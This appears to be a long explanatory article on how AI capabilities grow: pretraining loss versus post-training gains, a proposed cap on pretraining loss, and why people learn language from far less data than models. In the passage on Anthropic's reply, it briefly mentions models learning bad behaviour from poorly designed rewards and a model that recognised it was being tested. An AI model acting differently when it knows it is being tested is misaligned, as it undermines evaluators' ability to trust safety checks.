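| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |

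The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index created by the research organisation Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model gets a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with their public ones, which probably favours Claude slightly.

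GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improve by 16.6 points a year, so 22 points is more than a year's normal progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. With GPT-4.5, by contrast, OpenAI mainly increased the model's size. Its loss was clearly lower than GPT-4o's, but it scored only 10 points higher, less than half of o3's gain.

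Epoch AI notes that in the same few months that reinforcement learning changed, developers also gave models more compute for each answer and trained them to write out long chains of reasoning. Three of its four measures of ability started to rise faster at about that time. The fourth, based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming, didn't. That test gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

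The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. This may understate the value of pretraining research. A developer can use a better recipe to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model, and the chart would show no improvement.

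The blogger nostalgebraist thinks that reinforcement learning may explain Anthropic's recent acceleration as well as OpenAI's earlier one. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have expanded its reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, though many people credit its acceleration to AI agents that help with research. Anthropic's loss figures complicate nostalgebraist's explanation because they show that its pretrained models were also improving. Fable 5 had a much lower loss than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of Fable 5's 29-point lead that explains.

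Ivanov's study estimates the size of gains that don't show up in the loss. It covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each pretrained model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, then fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's capability score from that loss and the release date.

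Among models with the same pretraining loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% (margin of error 35% to 75%) of the overall rate for the best open models, which improved by 13.3 points a year. All the models in the sample already used reasoning, so the estimate excludes the initial jump between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' own models.

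The other 48% covers everything that lowers pretraining loss, including the better data and recipes that Patel and Han tested as well as size. The two halves also depend on each other. Reinforcement learning provides little signal if the pretrained model almost never succeeds at a task. Raschka describes pretraining as the source of a model's knowledge, and later training as what lets the model use it.

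### Anthropic's reply and its compute figures

Pachocki published the loss figures as part of a safety proposal. Under it, AI companies would agree on limits for pretraining loss and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4, 2026 with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it would be a poor limit by itself.

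As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan pointed out that a limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. A company could also make its loss look worse with little downside, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Customers pay for the finished model, not for a low loss. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never wrote the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable.

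Kaplan also worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely on more intensive reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated safety checks, bad behaviour was less common in models with stronger pretraining. Scores for bad behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning, alongside other measures such as capability scores after training and how much AI speeds up AI research.

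Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took much less. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked with Kaplan on the 2020 scaling laws, said these models included some that advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, not just more compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figures include reinforcement learning.

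In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. But a smaller model can overtake a larger one within months, judging by their losses. Opus 5.5 comes from a smaller line than Fable, but its loss of 0.243 in September was lower than Fable 5's 0.250 in June. Nesov suspects that new pretraining methods made the difference and estimates that they were worth about three times the compute.

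Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay among the leaders without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single model. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments and for producing artificial training data. The compute total for one training run leaves out the failed experiments that led to its training method.

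### How much credit does scale deserve?

A model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 300 times as much compute as GPT-3, or about 2.5 orders of magnitude more. Patel and Han's gains from data and models multiply to the equivalent of about 44 times the compute, or a little over 1.5 orders of magnitude. By this rough calculation, extra compute supplied about three-fifths of the progress in pretraining.

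The true share could be quite different, because Patel and Han's figure comes from tiny models and covers slightly different years, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than the calculation assumes. Magic's result suggests a larger role for data and methods, since its model matched a leading 2026 model using less compute than GPT-3 did. If pretraining accounts for about half of recent progress, as Ivanov's estimate implies for open models, larger pretraining runs account for perhaps a third of the total.

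"Scale did it" is therefore a good description of the step from small to large versions of GPT-3, where the data and methods stayed the same, but a poor one of the step from GPT-4o to o3 if "scale" means training a bigger network on more text. Someone could defend the claim more easily by also counting the compute spent on reinforcement learning, experiments and longer answers as scale, but it would then no longer mean that developers changed little except the size of their models.

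## How much less data do people need than AI models?

By the age of 20, a person has heard and read between 30 million and 400 million words. Developers now train language models on tens of trillions of tokens. People therefore learn language from at least several hundred times less data than models do, and often more than 100,000 times less. Part of that gap comes from unequal comparisons. When an adult and a trained model both start on an unfamiliar game, the best models of late 2026 improve with practice almost as much as people do. But nobody has yet trained a model from scratch on only as much language as a child encounters and matched a child's abilities.

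### Counting the words

Researchers estimate how many words a child hears by recording samples and extrapolating. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, takes a million words a month as a rough upper limit on the speech around a child, and 100,000 a month for children who hear very little. At those rates, a five-year-old has heard 60 million or 6 million words. Someone who hears a million words a month until age 20 and reads two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years may reach 400 million.

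Other estimates fall within this range. Extrapolating from recordings of children under four gives tens of millions of words by age 12. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, round this up to 100 million. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel assumes that people hear and see about 2,000 words an hour and puts the total by adulthood at about 200 million tokens. Over 18 years of 16 waking hours a day, that rate gives about 210 million words, or 280 million tokens, but the difference hardly matters given how much more data models need.

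The table shows how many times more language three models read than four people, counting a token as three-quarters of a word.

| Person | Words | GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | Chinchilla (1.4 trillion) | Qwen3-8B (36 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 560 | 2,600 | 68,000 |
| Adult, by Patel's estimate | 200 million | 1,100 | 5,300 | 135,000 |
| Child of about 12 | 100 million | 2,300 | 10,500 | 270,000 |
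| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 38,000 | 175,000 | 4.5 million |

Published ratios differ mainly because they compare different people and different models. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, say models typically need three or four orders of magnitude more data than children. Frank, writing when the largest known training sets held a few trillion tokens, put the gap at three orders of magnitude or more for the most literate adults and up to five for children. Patel's figure of nearly a million comes from the top of the current range, since 200 trillion tokens divided by 200 million is a million. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives about four orders of magnitude for a 12-year-old, but its own figures of 100 million words for the child and 15 to 40 trillion tokens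 for recent models imply more than five.

These ratios are based on how much text developers used, which may be far more than a model needs to match a person. Developers often train well past the compute-optimal amount, and the text covers dozens of languages, computer code and every profession, which is more than any one person learns. GPT-3 is a better guide to the minimum, because its training text was about 1,100 times what the adult in Patel's comparison took in, and it still had clear weaknesses.

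### Training models on 100 million words

A more direct test is to train a model on as much language as a child gets and measure what it learns. The BabyLM challenge has done this since 2023. Entrants can train a model of any design on any text, up to a limit of 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers also supply a ready-made collection. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 100-million-word version contained 29 million words of conversations with children, 26 million from children's books, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. Most of the rest was adult conversation.

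The first two rounds let entrants train on the same text as many times as they liked. More passes gave better scores, which favoured teams with more computing power. Children also don't hear every sentence a hundred times. Since 2025 the organisers have limited training to the equivalent of ten passes through the text. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), by entrants in the latest round, gives the limits as a billion words in the main track and 100 million in the smaller one, counting repeats.

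The best-known test in the contest is BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people choose the correct sentence about 90% of the time, and their pooled judgements score 96%.

| Model | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
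|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design (standard comparison in 2026) | 65% | 75% |
| SubSegGPT (2026) | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-BERT (winner in 2024) | 81% | 86% |

The GPT-BERT scores come from *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), and the other scores come from *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026). SubSegGPT learns how to divide words into tokens during training, while most models use a fixed division. GPT-BERT trains on predicting the next token and on filling in hidden tokens, for which it can use the text on both sides.

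The fill-in task greatly affects data efficiency. Bazin and colleagues report that ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner, scored 80% after training on 10 million words, more than the GPT-2 design scored after training on 100 million. Extra data also brought diminishing returns, and much of the learning happened in the first 10 million words.

GPT-BERT's results slightly overstate its data efficiency, for two reasons. It won before the organisers limited how many times a model could train on the same text. Also, a third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, which was written by a much larger language model, so its 100 million words carried some of what that model had learned from far more text.

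In 2025, no new entry in the main track beat GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained within the new limit for comparison. The best entry averaged 58.4 on the language tests, against 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. In the 10-million-word track, the winner beat GPT-BERT by 58.3 to 57.3.

### What small models fail to learn

Charpentier and colleagues found that some BabyLM models scored about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so the gap looks almost closed if BLiMP is the only measure. After the first round, Wilcox (2025) and the other organisers concluded that a model can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized dataset, although not yet in the way a child plausibly does.

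Bazin and colleagues are less impressed, because scores fall sharply on the rarer constructions that linguists care about most. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front and gets "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who had noticed only that questions begin with "is" might move the first one, producing "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Models trained on conversations with children failed to learn the correct rule. In another study, GPT-2 models barely beat chance at forming questions and did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million. By the age of five, after hearing roughly 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

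Small models also lack in-context learning. The organisers had hoped to test entrants' models by giving them instructions in the prompt, but models trained on so little data couldn't follow them reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the attention patterns needed for in-context learning develop only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times the language a 12-year-old has heard. Frank points out that a child who has heard much less language than average can still learn a new board game at school.

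### What helped and what didn't

The most successful BabyLM entries changed the model's design or its training task. One 2025 winner hid words more often when its model predicted them poorly, so more of the training went to what the model hadn't learned. Simpler improvements, such as cleaning the text and choosing better training settings, also helped. In The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a researcher who took part in 2024 says that recombining the data in new ways can partly make up for having less of it.

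Several ideas borrowed from childhood have disappointed:

- **Simple text first.** Many entrants arranged the text from easy to hard, judging difficulty by sentence length, variety of words or complexity of grammar. This was the most popular approach in 2025, but it has never brought consistent gains.
- **Speech to children.** GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. In another study, a mixture of child-oriented text did beat Wikipedia, so the evidence is mixed.
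- **Images.** *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a collection of text and pictures that the organisers added that year. No entry that used it beat the organisers' own models. In 2025 there was only one entry, which scored 27% on tests with images, compared with about 50% for the organisers' models.
- **A teacher.** In 2025 a larger model could correct or grade the learner's writing. The winner averaged 54.4 on the language tests, barely ahead of the organisers' 54.1 and well behind GPT-BERT.

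The failure of images to help the models is weak evidence that sight doesn't help children learn language. Half of the words in that track were in captions, which are a poor substitute for conversation, and entrants had to use ready-made encodings of the pictures. For the 2026 round, BabyLM has brought images and teachers into its main tracks and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

### Do the senses supply the missing data?

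A count of words leaves out everything else a child sees, hears and touches. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, estimated how much data a child receives through the eyes. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres in total. At 10 bytes per fibre per second, they would carry 1,150 terabytes during the 16,000 hours a child is awake in the first four years. LeCun compared this with 10 trillion tokens of text, which take up 20 terabytes at two bytes per token. By this estimate, a four-year-old has received 57 times as much data as a model trained on that text.

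The LessWrong post makes three corrections to LeCun's comparison. Measurements of guinea-pig eyes suggest about 10 bits per fibre per second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the post counts the second eye as adding only 20% to the first eye's data. The largest known text collections have grown to 40 trillion tokens.

| | LeCun's method | The post's estimate |
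|---|---|---|
| Visual data by age 12 | 3,450 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Text for a model, as stored | 20 terabytes | 80 terabytes |
| Visual data divided by stored text | 170 | 4 |
| The same, with the text compressed | – | 15 |

By the post's figures, a 12-year-old has received about 15 times as much visual information as a modern training collection contains. Patel reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He estimates all sensory experience by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, hundreds of times less than the text used to train a leading model. The two estimates count different things. If 12 years of vision came to 100 billion tokens, each token would contain about 24,000 bits of the post's visual data, while a token of text contains about four bits. Neither estimate measures how much a child learns from what it sees, since an hour spent looking at a wall sends a great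 deal of data down the optic nerve but teaches very little.

People born blind provide better evidence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to the post, points out that people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are essentially as intelligent as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. If people needed so few words because they take in so much visual data, blind children should need much more language or end up less capable.

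Estimates of how much sensory data a blind child misses are uncertain. Byrnes thinks that vision makes up more than 99% of sensory data, so the child would miss almost all of it. The post suggests that sound, touch and movement together might add about as much as vision, so the child would miss only about half. Blind children's development shows that a child doesn't need all the usual sensory data. But they still handle objects, move around and talk with people about what they are doing, so their development doesn't show that a child could learn language from words alone.

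Patel makes a similar argument using the example of deaf people, who take in less language if they can use only signing and reading. This argument is less convincing, because sign languages are full languages, and a deaf child in a signing household may miss very little language. Byrnes also notes that any comparison that counts a child's vision should also count the images in a model's training data.

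### Did evolution do the pretraining?

The human genome is probably too small to give a newborn's brain what a model has to learn from trillions of tokens. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds about 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which would be right at one byte per base pair.) Only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 450 times as much as the genome, and Patel puts the leading models of 2026 in the terabytes.

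The genome therefore can't contain anything like a trained model's list of parameter values. Programming and contract law are also too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

The genome could easily contain instructions for building a good learner. The program that trains a neural network is tiny compared with the network it produces, and the same may be true of the genome and the brain. Frank describes two versions of this idea. In one, infants are born with a basic grasp of objects, people and events. In the other, the brain's layout leads them to acquire one very quickly.

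Evolution may also have supplied drives that direct learning, such as curiosity, fear of pain and interest in other people. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that these drives could matter more than the brain's learning rule. The best evidence from AI is about curiosity. Some old Atari games give so few rewards that a program trying actions at random never discovers what to do. Rewarding the program Agent57 for reaching situations it hadn't seen before got it past the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used set.

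If evolution did give people a better way of learning, that explains the gap, but the gap is still real. To close it, developers would have to find something that works as well as what the genome encodes, and the genome's size suggests that it could be described briefly.

### Do children choose better data?

Children can influence what they learn from by looking away, asking questions or trying things out, whereas a language model doesn't choose its pretraining text. *The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) studied when infants of seven and eight months looked away from sequences of simple events on a screen. They were most likely to do so when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. So even before they can speak, infants give more attention to material they can probably learn from.

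Children also influence what adults say to them, since much of what they hear comes in conversations they take part in. Frank lists this as one of three possible explanations for their efficiency. Bazin and colleagues cite several studies of children learning English in which speech directed at the child helped and overheard speech had little effect. But Tsimane children in Bolivia still learn to talk, although adults rarely speak to them directly.

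Models can benefit from choosing their data too. BabyLM entrants gained little by ordering the text themselves, but methods that used the model's own predictions to choose what it studied next had a substantial effect. Reinforcement learning goes further, because it gives a model feedback on its own mistakes. These gains are still small compared with the gap between models and people. The BabyLM winner that concentrated on hard words finished one point ahead of the best comparison model in its track.

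### Learning a new video game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much adults' earlier experience helps them with a new task. They built a simple game with platforms, ladders, a key and a door, then made versions that hid familiar clues without changing the underlying game.

In some versions, plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures, so players couldn't recognise a ladder or a monster. Others added distracting blocks, hid the platforms against a textured background, gave identical objects different appearances or turned the game on its side. Most of these changes made people noticeably slower. When the researchers hid the main clues about objects all at once, the average time to finish rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20. Players began to explore almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising moves.

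A program that learned a similar game by reinforcement learning was largely unaffected when the researchers removed the meaning of the objects, because it had started with no information that keys open doors. But it learned more slowly when objects of the same type no longer looked alike.

In this game, prior knowledge made people at least ten times faster. The full effect is probably larger, because the players could still use their knowledge of how to navigate, press buttons and tell one object from another. Prior knowledge also explains much of the gap in some famous comparisons. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II from about 18 years' worth of human games and then, by the LessWrong post's estimate, some 13,300 years of play against itself. People can become competitive in less than a year, but they already know what a map, an army and a wall are when they start.

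### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, or about 330,000 times the teenager's distance. Tesla owners have driven 10 billion miles with the company's supervised self-driving software, or about 17 million times the teenager's distance.

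The LessWrong post objects that the teenager's 20 hours come after almost two decades of learning about space, objects and other people's behaviour. A fairer comparison could count all of a 16-year-old's roughly 90,000 waking hours as driving at 30 miles an hour, which gives 2.7 million miles. Waymo's cars have still covered about 70 times that distance, and Tesla's about 3,700 times. Patel says a gap of at least three or four orders of magnitude remains after this adjustment, which fits Tesla's figure but not Waymo's.

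These mileages are only a rough guide to training data. Some of the miles come from cars in ordinary use, and Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. The companies want their cars to drive more safely than a teenager, since new drivers are not very safe and a driverless car has nobody to take over. The network must also fit on a computer in the car, so it's far smaller than a leading language model.

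Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of practice with a company's whole dataset is unfair, but offers a harder test. Developers would let a general learning program spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then give it 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes says no existing method would produce a human-level driver this way. If one could, Byrnes argues, somebody would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

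The post's author accepts that some ideas are still missing but doubts they will be exotic. The author gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of a method that already learns Atari games quickly could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this. Two years would be much less driving than Waymo or Tesla has used, but still hundreds of times what a teenager needs.

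According to Patel, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with such robots.

### Practising a board game

Researchers can now test language models on a new task under nearly the same conditions as people. Epoch AI does this with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the opening section once, and players can complete up to 21 objectives.

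The first results, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), showed no improvement in the leading models over as many as 30 playthroughs, even though they could take notes. An expert scored 20, far more than any of the models.

The models struggled most with managing fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. An expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and got through 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got through fewer than eight rounds. The models also kept choosing similar decks when they should have been experimenting. Giving them a player's written strategy advice helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives.

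That summer Epoch AI recruited 15 people to play the same version for $30 an hour, and 13 of them finished. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, each player, human or AI, normally has ten playthroughs, and the better of the last two counts as the score. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou then named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

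Epoch AI measures improvement slightly differently for people and models. For people, it compares their last two playthroughs with their first two. For a model, it compares a full run with a separate run of only two playthroughs, in which the model has to aim for a good score immediately. People knew that their early games wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them, which would make their improvement look larger. If so, the models are even closer to people than the comparison suggests, although Epoch AI saw no sign of anyone wasting the early games.

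Playing well is also different from learning quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored above the average person partly by finding one card that let it avoid much of the game. The best human player had found the same trick, and Epoch AI later banned the card so that the test would measure broader learning.

The models don't change their parameters while they play. They learn by writing notes and by carrying forward summaries when their input grows too long. In an outside audit, Generality Labs found that these were the only plausible ways to learn in the test, and that the models often left contradictions in their notes or filled them with irrelevant stories. It also argued that the models would learn more with a better setup.

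Ten playthroughs give a model the same amount of practice as a person, so on this new task the best models now need little or no extra data. But this is only one text game with clear objectives. According to Patel, AI companies train models in many professional skills by paying hundreds of experts to write examples and marking guides, and the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person, by comparison, doesn't need 100 teachers to learn a new programming language.

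### Which parts of the gap remain?

In a fair comparison, the size of the gap depends on the ability. The gap is small for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, since a model trained on the 100 million words a child encounters scores within a few points of a person. For in-context learning, models seem to need at least 20 to 40 times as much language as a child before the necessary attention patterns appear. GPT-3, which could learn in context, was trained on more than 2,000 times as much language as a 12-year-old has encountered. Ratios above 100,000 overstate the difference in learning because they count data for knowledge that no person has and training beyond the compute-optimal amount.

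Prior experience explains much of the gap on new tasks, and little of the gap remains in Epoch AI's board game. But prior experience can't explain the gap in learning a first language, because the child has no earlier language to build on. Sensory experience and active learning probably help children learn language, but the evidence from blind children and from BabyLM doesn't suggest that they account for a factor of a thousand. The remaining explanations are the way the brain learns, which evolution may have improved in ways developers haven't matched, and the brain's size, since it has far more synapses than any language model has parameters.

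## Would a model as large as the brain need as little data as a person?

An ordinary language model as large as the brain, trained in the usual way, would probably still need more data than a person. Under the standard scaling law, unlimited parameters would reduce the data a compute-optimal model needs by less than a factor of ten, but people learn from at least several hundred times less language than models do. However, the law comes from fairly small models that read each passage only once, and nobody has trained a network as large as the brain on as little language as a child hears. Size could therefore matter more than the law implies, especially if developers changed how they train very large networks.

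The argument that size explains human data efficiency has five steps:

1. A human brain has between 100 trillion and 300 trillion synapses.
2. A synapse does roughly the job of a parameter. Its strength controls how much one cell affects another, and learning changes that strength.
3. The largest language models have perhaps 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters. These are outsiders' estimates.
4. Larger models need less data to reach a given loss.
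5. People may therefore need so little data because their brains are 10 to 60 times as large as the largest models.

Brains and language models also developed under opposite constraints. A person can hear only a limited amount of language in a lifetime, but evolution could add synapses as long as people ate more to support them. Developers had plenty of text but too little compute, so they trained smaller models on more text. Steven Byrnes rejects the argument that the brain's size explains why people need less data, but he grants that it is coherent and says it is popular among people who work on language models.

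### How many synapses does the brain have?

*Scale of the Human Brain*, by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that the brain has 180 trillion to 320 trillion synapses. The estimate starts from the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, where studies of tissue samples suggest there are about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 140 trillion in total. AI Impacts found no convincing counts for the rest of the brain, so it scaled this number up. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy. If synapses are spread in proportion to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex, and if in proportion to energy use, about 2.3 times as many.

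Beren Millidge, a researcher who has written about brains and AI, estimated in 2022 that the brain has far fewer effective parameters, between 10 trillion and 30 trillion. Millidge assumed that the cortex has 16 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, which gives 16 trillion. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but nearly all of them have only about five connections each, so Millidge estimated that it adds no more than a trillion.

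Most of the disagreement comes from using 1,000 synapses per neuron instead of 7,000. Millidge chose the low end of the usual range partly because many neurons are of types with fewer connections and partly because 1,000 is easy to work with. The tissue studies support the higher figure. If the lower one is right, the argument from size is much weaker, because the largest models are already nearly as big as a brain and still need vastly more data than a person.

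Millidge also divided the cortex by function and compared each part with the AI models of 2022.

| Ability | Share of the cortex | Millidge's estimate, in parameters | A model of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Up to 6% | 400 billion to 700 billion | PaLM, 540 billion |
| Vision | About 30% | 3 trillion to 5 trillion | Stable Diffusion, about 0.9 billion |
| Hearing | About 7% | 700 billion to 1 trillion | Whisper, 1.2 billion |

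Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, came close to human accuracy with several hundred times fewer parameters than Millidge estimates the brain uses for hearing. Either the brain uses its synapses wastefully or, as seems likely, it does much more with sound than transcribe speech.

By this count, PaLM was already about as large as the brain's language areas, yet Google trained it on thousands of times more words than a child hears. That is evidence against size as the explanation for the gap, but the count may be too narrow. Understanding a sentence about a missed train also draws on memory, a sense of time and knowledge of other people. The brain handles much of that outside its language areas, while a language model has to fit all of it into the same parameters.

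### Is a synapse worth one parameter?

Synapses are noisy, and each probably stores only a few bits. GPT-3's parameters take up 16 bits each, but developers can often compress a trained model to about four bits per parameter, so this difference in precision may not matter much. Synapses can change over timescales from moments to years, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so one synapse could be equivalent to more than one parameter.

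A neuron is also more complicated than a unit in an artificial network. Its inputs arrive along branches called dendrites, which may combine or block signals before they reach the cell body. Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. If all that complexity is useful, the brain is equivalent to a far larger model than its synapse count implies.

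But a detailed imitation of a neuron may include many details that don't matter to its function. Byrnes compares this to a transistor, which engineers can describe with a 22-parameter physical model even though its job in a computer is to be on or off. Beniaguev and colleagues also didn't test how many real neurons it would take to imitate an artificial unit, and it might take many.

Gwern Branwen (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, points out that GPT-3 has less than a five-hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but doesn't seem to know or do that much less than a person. Some children who lose half their brain early in life also develop surprisingly well. Both suggest that the brain has many more connections than it strictly needs. The extra connections could still help with learning, though, because a power law predicts only a small loss from halving a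 network that is already enormous.

It is also unclear how to measure the size of a mixture-of-experts model. Sean Goedecke writes in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* that Kimi K3 has just under 3 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion at a time. A brain's 100 trillion synapses are about 33 times the model's total parameter count and 2,000 times the number it uses for any one token. Neither ratio is clearly right, because the inactive parameters still store knowledge but don't help with the current token, and the brain doesn't use all of its neurons at once either.

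One synapse could easily be equivalent to ten parameters, or to a tenth of one. Under the standard scaling law, though, a tenfold error in this ratio has little effect on the answer.

### What would unlimited parameters save?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel considers a model with as many parameters as anyone could want. The objection uses the Chinchilla law, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

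loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The saving in data follows in four steps.

1. In a compute-optimal model, α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. The parameter term, A/N^α, is therefore β/α times as large as the data term, B/D^β.
2. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term falls to zero.
3. The data term can then grow until the loss is back where it started. It can become 1 + β/α times as large as before.
4. The data term is proportional to D^−β, so the model can manage with less data by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

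With the published constants, the factor is (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the law, and their corrected constants give about 7.1. Patel rounds the factor to ten.

The table shows how much text larger models would need, under the corrected law, to reach the same loss as a compute-optimal model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's figure for the largest current models.

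| Parameters | Tokens needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 75 trillion | – |
| 100 trillion | 18 trillion | 4-fold |
| 300 trillion | 15 trillion | 5-fold |
| Unlimited | 10 trillion | 7-fold |

A model with 100 trillion parameters would need about as much data as one with 300 trillion, so the argument doesn't depend on an exact count of synapses. Even a model with unlimited parameters would need nearly 80,000 times as much language as a 12-year-old has heard.

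The law can also estimate how well a model of unlimited size would do with a child's data, which is a hundred million words, or about 133 million tokens. The data term would be 2.2 and the total loss 4.0, compared with about 2.0 for GPT-3 under the same law. A model with 36 million parameters, less than a third the size of the smallest GPT-2, could reach 4.0 by training on about 950 million tokens. If the law held this far outside the range of the measurements, a network of any size would learn very little from what a child hears.

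Patel concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether".

### When would extra size save more?

Patel's factor applies to models with a compute-optimal balance of parameters and data. Many real models have far fewer parameters relative to their data. More of their loss comes from having too few parameters, so a larger model could save more data.

If the parameter term is k times as large as the data term, the same reasoning shows that unlimited parameters reduce the data requirement by a factor of (1 + k)^(1/β). Under the corrected law, where β is 0.366, a 10,000-fold reduction requires 1 + k to be 10,000^0.366, or about 29, so k must be about 28. In a compute-optimal model, k is only 1.05. With the published β of 0.28, k would have to be about 12.

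| Saving from unlimited parameters | k | Training text, relative to the compute-optimal amount for the model's size |
|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 1.05 | 1 |
| 100-fold | 4.4 | 50 times |
| 1,000-fold | 11.5 | 700 times |
| 10,000-fold | 28 | 8,000 times |

The last two columns show that the savings are large because a small model trained on 8,000 times the usual amount of text gains almost nothing from most of it. A larger model could reach the same loss without that text, but by this calculation it would still be far less efficient than a person.

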